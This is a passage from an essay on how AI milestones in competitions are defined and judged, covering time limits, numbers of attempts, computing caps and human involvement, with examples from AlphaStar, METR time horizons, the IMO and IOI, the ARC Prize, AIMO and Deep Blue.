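In January 2019 DeepMind showed AlphaStar beating two professional players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. The company pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, but many players were not satisfied. A professional's count includes many redundant clicks, while AlphaStar wasted few actions and in battles gave bursts of precise orders that no human could match. It could also see everything visible to its units across the whole map at once, whereas a person sees one screenful at a time and has to move the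 camera. Komincz won a later live game against a version that had to control a camera, although DeepMind had trained that version for only about a week.

DeepMind then tightened the rules so that winning would depend more on strategy and less on reflexes. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), published in Nature, Vinyals and colleagues made AlphaStar play through a camera view and limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Under these restrictions, it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three playable races and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

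The short window matters more than the number of actions allowed. Twenty-two actions in five seconds is a rate of 264 a minute, close to AlphaStar's earlier average. But a limit of 264 per minute would let a program save up its actions and use them all in one ten-second battle, while the five-second window allows it only 44 in that time.

The olympiad has no rule like AlphaStar's restriction, because no student writes fast enough to need one. A language model may produce and discard hundreds of pages in the time a student takes to write one. The nearest equivalent would be a cap on how much text the model may generate, which would limit computing more than time.

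### Rating the task by human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does not count the machine's time in its best-known measure. It rates each task by how long a skilled person takes, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the system's 50% time horizon.

To calculate it, METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In its basic form the curve is

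```
p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

In November 2026 METR published an update that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI systems need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot showed the length of task that leading models could manage doubling every four months, and some abilities were still growing exponentially in the update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models did worse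 on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

A time horizon describes how much uninterrupted human labour a system can replace, not how long the system worked. METR (2026) lists confusing the two as the first misreading in its note on the measure's limitations. Systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than a person would. METR does not publish their exact times because these vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the software around it.

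A time horizon therefore can't show whether a system met a contest's time limit. If two systems have the same horizon, one could take ten minutes on a problem and the other ten hours. The horizon also doesn't guarantee success on every shorter task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

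Human time still helps describe how hard a contest is. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who estimated that top humans need about 10 minutes for a problem from the AIME, the American contest with whole-number answers, and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem. By METR's definition, the olympiad would count as six tasks of an hour or two each, not one nine-hour task, because six people could each take one problem.

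Even so, human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking a person 2 minutes were not much easier for AI systems than those taking 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If mathematics behaves like software in this respect, and it may not, the step from the AIME to the IMO was bigger than the step from 1-minute problems to the AIME.

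Olympiad time limits make it hard to estimate how long a problem takes humans. Only five students solved the last problem of 2024, all within the four-and-a-half-hour session. Averaging their times would rate the problem as no longer than that, even though hundreds of strong students failed to solve it in the same session. METR's averages also leave out failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more robust than any single figure, and whether a model reaches a milestone such as "a time horizon of 24 hours" could depend on how METR treats people who gave up.

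### Should the students' clock apply?

The best reason to enforce the time limit is that the medal boundaries depend on it. Gold began at 29 points in 2024 because 58 of the 609 contestants reached that score within the time limit. Given three days, many would have scored higher, and the boundary would have risen too because medals go by rank. An untimed 28 and a timed 29 are effectively scores on different exams, so "one point short of gold" is a doubtful description of the performance, even though the arithmetic is correct.

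A deadline also prevents the developer from deciding how long the machine gets. Without one, the machine can run until it succeeds or the developer gives up. If the limit is fixed beforehand, everyone can see that a machine that hasn't succeeded by the deadline has failed.

On the other side, the limit of four and a half hours was chosen for teenagers who have to eat and sleep, and it has no mathematical significance. Somebody who wants a proof of an open conjecture would gladly wait three days for it. The limit also favours rich companies, which may be able to buy enough machines to meet it when a poorer company with the same program can't.

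Epoch AI gave little weight to the extra days because engineers can usually speed up a working method, and Google DeepMind's next entry did finish within the time limit. But Luong and Lockhart describe that entry as a language model that worked in English, not a faster AlphaProof. Its speed is good evidence that slow results tend not to stay slow for long, but it provides no evidence that AlphaProof's own method could have finished within a session.

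The case for enforcing the time limit seems stronger to me when the milestone compares the machine with the contestants, as a claim to a "silver medal" does. If the milestone is only that a machine can prove olympiad problems, taking three days should be reported but is no reason to reject the result. Developers can serve readers interested in either milestone by giving one score for the end of the exam and another for the days after it, as Axiom did for the 2025 Putnam. Reported this way, the 2024 result would have been 7 points at the deadline and 28 after three days.

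Anyone who sets a time limit for a milestone also has to specify when the clock starts, how long it runs, and whether it covers each session or the whole paper. The perfect scores of 2026 were achieved within a set time limit, but nobody has disclosed how long it was, so the scores can't yet settle a bet that requires the students' four and a half hours.

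## How many attempts may the system make?

A time limit does not restrict how many solutions a machine may write. An olympiad student can fill as much scratch paper as the session allows but hands in one script per problem, while a system with enough processors can write thousands of complete solutions in the same session.

- Best-of-n: the system submits whichever of its n complete solutions a judge prefers.
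- Majority vote: the system answers the same question many times and submits the most common answer.
- Parallel reasoning: the system follows several lines of thought at once within a single run, then compares or merges them before giving one answer.
- Repeated submission: the system sends a solution to an automatic judge, learns whether it passed and sends another if it failed.

### What extra attempts are worth

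If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%.

But an olympiad marks only one submission. If the system picks one of its attempts at random, its chance of submitting a correct solution is still 10%, so the gain from 10% to 97% depends on how reliably a correct solution can be picked out. Lean can do this for formal proofs. A test suite can do it for programs, with a small risk that a bad program passes. A proof in ordinary language needs a judge who can follow it, and that judge may be wrong.

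Suppose exactly one of the 32 proofs is correct and a model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament. The correct proof has to win five rounds. If the model picks it over a wrong proof 80% of the time, the correct proof wins the tournament with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 95% per round, the probability is about 77%.

Majority voting needs no judge, but it works only where answers can match exactly, as with the whole-number answers on the AIME, and where the right answer is the most common one. A right answer given in 30% of attempts wins if the other answers are scattered, but loses if another 40% of attempts make the same mistake. In that case, more attempts only make the vote more certain to fail.

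The formula also overestimates success when repeated attempts fail on the same problems. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine has an average success rate of 10%, and it still solves only 10% of the problems when it gets 32 attempts at each.

### The 2024 informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. Contestants write programs, and an automatic judge runs them against official tests. Each of the six problems is worth up to 100 points and consists of subtasks, such as solving the problem for small inputs only. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask, so a wrong program uses up one submission but doesn't lower their score.

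OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training in programming. The company's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system chose its submissions:

1. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model made up 256 test inputs per subtask, and the system grouped together all programs that gave identical outputs on them.
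3. The system ranked the groups using a learned estimate of quality and the programs' failures on public and self-made tests. A group dropped in the ranking each time the system submitted a program from it.
4. The system submitted the best program from the best group, rotating through the subtasks from the hardest down, and abandoned a subtask once it had full marks there.

This procedure earned 213 points, which put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile of the contest. The gold medal began at about 360.

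| System | Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Score | Reached the gold line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, expected result | 50 | At random | 156 | No |
| o1-ioi, contest result | 50 | Grouping and ranking | 213 | No |
| o1-ioi, relaxed limit | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 | Yes |
| o3, tested after the contest | 50 | Most computing spent, out of 1,024 | 395.64 | Yes |

With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi passed the gold line by about two points. It could apparently write enough good programs for a gold medal but could not reliably pick them out. Its selection method scored 57 points more than chance, and letting the official judge select the programs added another 149. The score under the relaxed limit is a useful measure of what the model could produce, but it took 200 times as many submissions as students are allowed and can't count as gold under the IOI's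 rules.

OpenAI later ran its o3 model on the same problems. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computing. This selection rule was cruder than o1-ioi's, yet o3 scored 395.64 within the official limit. OpenAI says o3 had learned to check its own work, for instance by writing a simple, slow program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster solution. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, though it reports that the model's training data ended before the problems appeared.

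A limit on submissions doesn't limit how many programs a system can generate before choosing which to submit. AlphaCode, an earlier Google DeepMind system, generated up to a million candidates for a problem and submitted ten. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a gold-level score on the 2025 IOI from gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. The method, much like o1-ioi's, was to generate a large number of programs, group and rank them, and ration the submissions. OpenAI's own entry that year placed sixth against 330 human contestants under the 50-submission cap, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*.

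Developers can also give the judge's verdicts to the model as feedback. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that worked on the 2025 IOI problems in rounds, writing 40 candidate solutions in each round after reading the official judge's verdicts on its earlier submissions. It reached 439.28 points, a gold-level score, within 2,000 candidates, and 507.66 within 5,000. Students get verdicts too, so the feedback is fair. But the developers allowed up to 50 rounds for each subtask, whereas the IOI allows 50 submissions for each whole problem. Whether the run stayed within the students' limit depends on how many rounds ended in a submission.

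The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, penalizes wrong submissions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) explains that each one adds 20 minutes of penalty time if the team eventually solves the problem. Willison reports that OpenAI's 2025 system got 11 of 12 problems right on the first submission and the last on the ninth. Its eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes. A system that needed 100 submissions to solve one problem would get 33 hours of penalty time. But penalty time only separates teams that solved the same number of problems, so even 33 hours would not necessarily lower its rank.

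### Public models at the 2025 IMO

Proofs in ordinary language have no automatic judge like the IOI's. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested six publicly available models on the 2025 IMO. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them itself in a knockout tournament. Human graders marked only the winner. The researchers repeated the whole procedure four times per model and averaged the scores.

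GPT-5 came first with 16 points out of 42, at an average cost of about $54 per run of the exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 for $108, and Grok 4 scored 5 for $132. Bronze required 19 points, so no model would have won a medal, even with 32 tries at every problem.

Selection still made a large difference. One of the graders looked briefly through some of the unselected proofs, found many very weak and estimated that without the tournament, scores would have fallen below 10%, or about 4 points, compared with GPT-5's 16. The estimate is rough, but like the IOI result, it suggests that a typical single attempt was much worse than the submitted one. The grader also noticed that some rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the winners but contained more factual errors, so the models were not simply choosing the proofs that read best.

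More attempts did not help with the hardest problem, Problem 6. Each model wrote 128 proofs for it over the four runs, and none of the winning proofs earned a point.

How a tester combines repeated runs can matter as much as how a model picks its proofs. If a model has an even chance of solving each of six seven-point problems perfectly and otherwise scores zero, its average score is 21, however many times it takes the exam. If the tester runs it four times and keeps the best mark on each problem, the chance of full marks on a problem rises to 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%, and the expected total rises to about 39, even though the model has not improved.

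Balunovic and colleagues reported averages, but Cline took the best mark on each problem from several attempts in its unofficial test on the 2026 problems. Its listed prices cover only each model's single best run, so DeepSeek V4 Flash's 30 points for 12 cents may combine marks from several runs with the price of one. The gold cut-off was 29, so an ordinary run might not have reached gold.

The two conventions can also lead to different accounts of the same data. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5 points out of 7 on Problem 3 in the MathArena test, and Epoch AI counted the best of its four runs and credited it with solving the problem. Riehl wrote in Scientific American that none of the models tested had produced a completely correct solution, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's account.

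### What Google and OpenAI disclosed

Google and OpenAI both used parallel work to reach their 35-point scores in 2025. Luong and Lockhart don't say how many lines of solution Gemini Deep Think explored at once, or whether Google ran the whole system more than once. They say the system could combine these lines, which goes further than best-of-n because a partial result from one line can help complete another. This is closer to the team of six students Tao imagined, who share their progress during the exam.

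In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the team had scaled up parallel computing and that this had a "multi-agent component", meaning that several copies of a model worked on the task. He said the team probably could not say much about the exact techniques. Outsiders can't tell how many candidate proofs either company's model considered. OpenAI had been much more open about the IOI, where it published the number of candidates, the selection method and the score for random choice.

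According to the interview, the team spent a lot of computing on Problem 6, but no attempt was good enough, and the model eventually returned "no answer" instead of inventing a proof. This was a slightly poor contest tactic because, as Mowshowitz points out in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a competitor who wants the most points should hand in the best wrong solution available, in the hope of partial credit. But an admission of failure is more useful than a convincing false proof to a mathematician who would otherwise have to hunt for the error.

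### Is choosing part of solving?

Riehl objected that best-of-n resembles students pooling their scripts and handing in the best one, which they must choose using only their own judgement. In Tao's comparison, a team leader picks the best script and may recognise a correct proof that none of the students could have identified.

The difference matters because the usual reply to Riehl is that choosing without outside help is part of solving. A student who tries three approaches, sees that two have gaps and writes up the third has also selected from several attempts. Epoch AI's assessment of the 2025 results supports this view. The companies' models had a single submission per problem, and all five of their solutions were free of logical gaps. Epoch AI thought this reliability was the real accomplishment, since the field has no automatic check. The IOI scores show how hard it is to choose the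 right attempt. o1-ioi had generated gold-level programs but missed gold by almost 150 points because it couldn't identify them.

The reply is convincing when the system chooses among its own attempts, but it fails when a person or the official grader chooses. It also doesn't fully answer Riehl's complaint, because no student can write 32 full proofs of each problem in one session. Mowshowitz considers parallel attempts fair, but accepts that a separate category for systems limited to one line of thought or a fixed amount of computing could be reasonable. Such a category would also be more informative for ordinary users, who usually ask a question once and use the answer they get.

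### Wording the rule

"One attempt per problem" is ambiguous. It could refer to a proof, a submission or a complete run of the system. Researchers often report pass@1, the rate of success on the first attempt, but a first attempt in the MathArena test would already contain 32 proofs. More precise wordings give different verdicts:

- "The system writes only one solution to each problem" rules out best-of-n altogether. It is hard to apply to parallel reasoning, where the separate lines of thought may never become complete solutions.
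- "The system submits one solution to each problem, and no person or official grader assesses any other solution first" allows Riehl's students but excludes Tao's team leader. It also excludes Cline's method of keeping the best marks.
- "The system keeps to the contest's submission limit" accepts o3's 395.64 points at the IOI and rejects o1-ioi's 362.14, however many programs either system wrote in private.

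None of these stops a developer from running the whole system ten times and announcing only the best run. To prevent that, the rule has to fix the number of runs in advance and require the developer to report all of them.

A rule against outside graders should also specify which checking tools the system may use. Lean can confirm a proof without access to the contest's marks, and IOI contestants receive some public tests with each problem. A system that can freely consult the official tests, however, no longer has to judge its own programs. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, once gave systems an interactive grading tool for IOI problems. The company now marks only the program that remains when the attempt ends, and it lists the old and new scores separately because they are not comparable.

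## How much computing may be spent?

Olympiad rules don't cover how much computing a contestant may use, because students calculate by hand. In AI contests, a company that can spend freely can pay for more computing to partly make up for limits on time and submissions. Some of these contests therefore cap computing, so a system can reach the required score in one of them and still not win.

### How an organiser enforces a cap

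The most reliable way to limit computing is for the organiser to run the entry. Contestants upload a program to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and Kaggle runs it on a fixed set of chips and stops it when the time is up. The program can't do more calculation than those chips can do in that time, so nobody has to trust competitors' reports of how much computing they used.

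This works only if the competitor can hand the program over. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own computers, where an organiser can count only the text going in and out. The cap then has to be in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, or in dollars:

```
cost per task = tokens used × price per token / number of tasks
```

Tokens are easy to count, but they don't all take the same amount of computing. As a rough rule, a model does two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, parameters being the numbers it learned in training. A model that uses 400 billion parameters per token therefore does a hundred times as much calculation per token as one that uses 4 billion. A dollar cap partly allows for this, because bigger models tend to cost more, but it depends on prices that the seller can change.

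A contest can also combine methods. In SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a program receives two algebraic laws and must decide whether the first implies the second. For example, if x = x * y holds for all x and y, then x = x * x must hold, because y can be x. The program must support its answer with a Lean proof or a counterexample.

In the solo track, the program gets one hour per problem, after which the organiser's software shuts it down. The program can call a language model only through that software, and each reply is limited to 65,536 tokens. The software also sends proofs to the Lean judge and returns any error messages so that the program can try again.

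SAIR's marathon track has one budget for the whole set of problems. With 100 problems and the default settings, the budget is 30,000 seconds and about 3.3 million tokens, an average of five minutes and 32,768 tokens per problem. SAIR set this budget too low for a program to spend the reference amount on every problem, so a good entry must also choose which problems to spend more on.

### The ARC Prize and its 85% threshold

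An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the puzzles to test whether a machine can handle something it hasn't seen before. People find them fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version.

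The ARC Prize began in 2024 and offered a grand prize for a score of 85% on a private set of puzzles. Entries run on Kaggle without an internet connection, so they can't use commercial models such as GPT or Claude. Winners have to publish their code. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), a paper about one team's entry, gives the computing limit as four Nvidia L4 chips for 12 hours to attempt 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle.

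The organisers have put different dollar values on the limit. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, while ARC Prize asked for an efficiency of about $2.50 per puzzle in its 2025 rules. Kaggle can enforce only the limits on chips and hours.

ARC Prize also keeps a public leaderboard, separate from the prize, where commercial models can compete on a "semi-private" set of puzzles. In 2024 this leaderboard allowed about a thousand times Kaggle's computing budget. Even so, ARC Prize (2024) found that the best scores in the two competitions rose at much the same pace. The winning Kaggle team that year scored 53.5%, and no one won the grand prize.

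### o3-preview passes 85%

That changed on 20 December 2024, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced results for an early version of o3, now usually called o3-preview to distinguish it from the o3 that OpenAI later released. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested it on 100 semi-private puzzles at two levels of computing.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
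|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle, as now listed | About $27 | $4,560 |

The larger run used about 170 times as many tokens but took only about eleven times as long, so a time limit would have captured little of the difference in computing. At the listed prices, each additional puzzle solved cost about $38,000, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

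The 87.5% score did not win the prize. The larger run cost far too much, and the smaller one missed the threshold. A cheaper run wouldn't have qualified either, because OpenAI had not published the model and Kaggle's offline machines could not reach it. The score was also on the semi-private puzzles, whereas the prize required 85% on the private set.

ARC Prize nevertheless called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and denied that brute force alone explained it. It also promised to keep the grand prize open until somebody produced an efficient, open-source solution. These positions were consistent because a score of 85% was not enough on its own to win the prize.

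### One result at three prices

The public leaderboard has its own cap and admits only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The smaller o3-preview run qualified in December 2024. But OpenAI had not set a price for the model, so ARC Prize used another model's price, and later changed its choice of model twice.

Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the smaller setting on the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for the same run. The run used 111 million tokens, so the price rose from about $60 to about $600 per million tokens. The increase came in March 2025, when ARC Prize adopted the price of OpenAI's o1-pro. In December 2025 it switched to the o3-pro price of $80 per million.

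Applied to the semi-private runs, the three prices give these approximate costs:

| Price list | Price per million tokens | Smaller run, whole | Smaller run, per puzzle | Larger run, per puzzle | Smaller run under $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $2,010 | $20 | $3,420 | Yes |
| March 2025 | $600 | $20,100 | $201 | $34,200 | No |
| December 2025 | $80 | $2,680 | $27 | $4,560 | Yes |

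By this calculation, the cost of the 75.7% score was within the cap, then above it, then within it again, although the model's answers never changed. Anyone betting on whether a system would score 75% for under $10,000 would need to know which price list applied. The prices are easy to mix up even on a single page. ARC Prize's figure of $66,772 for the public puzzles still reflects the March price, and at $80 per million tokens that run would cost $8,880.

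The larger run exceeded the cap at all three prices. Its 5.7 billion tokens would cost less than $10,000 only if the price fell below about $1.75 per million. A price of $80 per million would take about five and a half years to fall that far if it halved every year, or about twenty months if it fell tenfold every year. The 87.5% score would then meet the dollar cap without any improvement in the model.

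The Kaggle prize limits each program to a set of chips and a number of hours. Cheaper tokens would not have helped, because a program needs the same amount of calculation whatever the chips cost to rent.

### From 24% to 91% under the cap

The 2025 contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24% for 20 cents per puzzle, and the grand prize again went unclaimed. The best commercial model at the time scored 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). That was within the $2.50 guideline, but the score was far below 85%, and the offline rule barred the model anyway.

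For 2026 the organisers changed the prize for reaching 85%. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the first eligible entry to reach that score wins a $150,000 bonus. The separate $275,000 grand prize goes to the best written account of a solution, scored on six criteria. Entries must still run offline, and their makers must still publish the code.

On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and that the four teams shared the $150,000. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Faisal treats 85% as the score that unlocked that prize, but that was the 2025 rule. Under the published 2026 rules, a high score earned the bonus, and the grand prize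 depended on the written account. A bet on "85% wins the ARC grand prize" could therefore be settled differently under each year's rules.

The 2026 competitions paid out nearly $1 million in total, including about $450,000 to Chen. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made up of small video games with no instructions. Tufa Labs had the best entry within Kaggle's limits, at 72.56%. It had also placed first in July, when ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first $37,500 milestone prize for the games.

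Commercial models did somewhat better outside those limits. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000. The ceiling on the leaderboard page that summer was $10,000. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the organisers' standard test.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize applies similar rules to mathematics. The trading firm XTX Markets set it up in November 2023 with a $10 million fund. Half of the money is for the first publicly shared model to perform at IMO gold-medal level in a competition that the organisers approve. Kaggle contests offer smaller progress prizes along the way, and their answers are whole numbers that a computer can mark.

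In the first of these contests, in 2024, programs had nine hours on one Nvidia P100 chip or two T4s to solve 50 problems. The winning team, Numina, solved 29. The second contest, which ended in April 2025, set harder problems and allowed five hours on four L4 chips, an average of six minutes per problem. Nvidia's NemoSkills team won by solving 34 of 50. In both contests the winners had to share their work openly.

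OpenAI and the organisers then tried o3-preview on 50 problems from the second contest, without Kaggle's limits. It solved well over 40. The result could not win a prize, because the model was closed and had used more computing than the other entrants could. But it showed that much of the difficulty came from the rules, since an existing model could solve most of the problems that were defeating the best programs running under them.

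The $5 million prize remained unclaimed after the second contest. A high score there could not have won it, because the contest asked for whole-number answers and IMO gold requires written proofs. Later olympiad results don't automatically meet the prize's terms either. The downloadable DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the 2026 gold cut-off in an unofficial test by Cline, a software company, but that test was not an approved competition. Whether a result meets the prize's terms also matters to forecasters, some of whom named AIMO as the source that would settle their questions.

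### Paying for knowledge as well as calculation

Like a time limit, Kaggle's cap covers only the final run, and successful teams use plenty of computing beforehand. The entry described in the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* learned from more than 2.3 million artificial puzzles. According to NVIDIA's account of NVARC's 2025 win, the team did the heavy reasoning before the capped run. The 20 cents per puzzle therefore excludes the cost of developing the program and covers only the cost of using it.

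The Hutter Prize accounts for some of that earlier work in an unusual way, by counting the bytes needed to store its results. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, offers money for compressing a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia into fewer bytes than the current record. The idea is that good compression depends on predicting the text, and good prediction depends on understanding it. Programs may use a single processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory for about 50 hours, with no graphics processor. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so anything it has learned in advance takes up bytes. A large language model would add far more bytes than it saved.

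A contest can also pay for the computing. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, programs found and repaired security flaws in software without human operators. Each finalist had $85,000 for cloud computers and $50,000 for calls to commercial language models. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Unlike the ARC Prize, this contest let entrants use the strongest models on the market, so it tested what a fixed sum could buy. Once the companies change or withdraw their models, however, nobody can repeat such a run exactly.

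### Are caps a good idea?

The simplest argument for a cap is that it lets people compete without a large company's money. Chen took first place in 2026 ahead of thousands of teams. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. The best entry a year earlier scored 24%, though on a different set of hidden puzzles. Without a cap, few people would have had a reason to build such a small model.

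Organisers must also be able to afford to check results. Kaggle received 15,154 entries in 2025. Running them all would cost about $760,000 at $50 each, or about $6.9 billion at the $456,000 now listed for o3-preview's larger run.

Chollet and the ARC Prize organisers treat efficiency as part of intelligence. On this view, a machine that finds a puzzle's rule after a handful of ideas has understood the puzzle better than one that needs a thousand. BusinessGhana's report *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* quotes a similar point from the philosopher Toby Ord. Some people had argued that even an expensive model would be cheaper than a human contractor, and Ord replied that o3 had needed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to get its best score.

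The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't say which resource to count. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

```
(human actions / AI actions)²
```

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine gets 1% of the credit for that level. A machine that needs 20 gets 25%. This penalises blind trial and error without drawing a line between passing and failing, but a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. The formula would have given GPT-6 Astra the same score if its run had cost $26 instead of $26,000.

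The main objection to caps is that they are arbitrary. Nobody can derive a limit of four L4 chips or $10,000 from a theory of intelligence, and organisers change the limits when it suits them. AIMO moved from P100s and T4s to L4s, and then to the much more powerful H100s for its third contest, which opened in November 2025. A rise in the winning score from one contest to the next therefore reflects better machines as well as better methods. The 2026 ARC rules left the hardware limits to be announced at the launch, so the jump from 24% to 91.25% can't be credited entirely to better programs until the hardware limits have been compared.

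Dollar caps also loosen as computing prices fall, so an old program can pass without having improved. This is a fault in a measure of scientific progress, but it may be an advantage for someone who wants to know when a machine will become cheaper than a person. For that purpose, ARC Prize's figure of $5 per puzzle for human labour would be a more meaningful cap than $10,000 for a whole run.

Caps also hide what is already possible. In late 2024, the top Kaggle contest entries solved little more than half of the ARC puzzles, while an OpenAI model could solve seven-eighths of them at enormous cost. The expensive result was more useful for predicting what AI would soon do. Within two years, small offline programs were scoring above 85% on a harder set.

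This objection is a strong reason not to treat a capped score as the limit of what AI can do, but a weak reason to remove caps from prizes. ARC Prize answered most of it by publishing uncapped scores alongside their costs. Readers can then apply whatever budget they think is appropriate, provided the listing also gives the number of tokens, which doesn't change when prices do.

People who set a milestone with a budget need to specify what the budget covers. "For under $10,000" could mean the cost of one puzzle, one complete run or every run the developer tried before announcing the best, and it could include or exclude training. If the model isn't on sale, they also need to specify whose price to use and on what date.

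## What may people do while the machine is performing?

In a Kaggle contest, the organiser runs each program on its own computers, without the makers' involvement. Most other machines perform with people nearby. Somebody moves the pieces for a chess computer, engineers restart a crashed server, and a researcher may read a language model's work as it appears. Their actions fall into four kinds.

- Operating is carrying out the machine's decisions or keeping it running, such as placing a chess piece on the square the program chose.
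- Repairing is changing the program between rounds, for example to correct a fault that the last game exposed.
- Steering is giving the system information or direction during a run, such as a hint.
- Substituting is doing part of the task in the machine's place.

Operating is harmless as long as the operator makes no choice that affects the result. Substituting means that a person makes the choice instead of the machine. Disputes tend to be about repairing and steering, or about suspicions that an operator secretly did more than operate.

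### The rules for Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Yergin (2005) posted the match rules on a computer-chess forum in *A Blast from the past*. An IBM operator entered Kasparov's moves into the computer and played its replies on the board. If Deep Blue broke down on its own turn, its clock kept running.

The rules also let IBM's operator offer a draw, accept one or resign without consulting Deep Blue. IBM could replace any hardware or software "at any time during play", provided it was not Kasparov's turn and any work in the playing hall was absolutely necessary. Read literally, this let engineers change the program in the middle of a game. No clause mentions changes between games, but IBM could presumably make those too.

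In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, explained why both sides had agreed beforehand to let people decide on draws. A program that rates its position as slightly better refuses every draw, even in endings that experts know nobody can win, and the game can drag on for hours.

Changes between games are harder to judge. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes the format as a machine and humans against one human. Kasparov had helpers too, including a grandmaster, and a human player also adjusts after a loss, but remains recognisably the same player from one day to the next. In *A new era*, a book written from Kasparov's side, Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich complain that after game 2 they could never be sure which Deep Blue he would face.

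### What the grandmasters contributed

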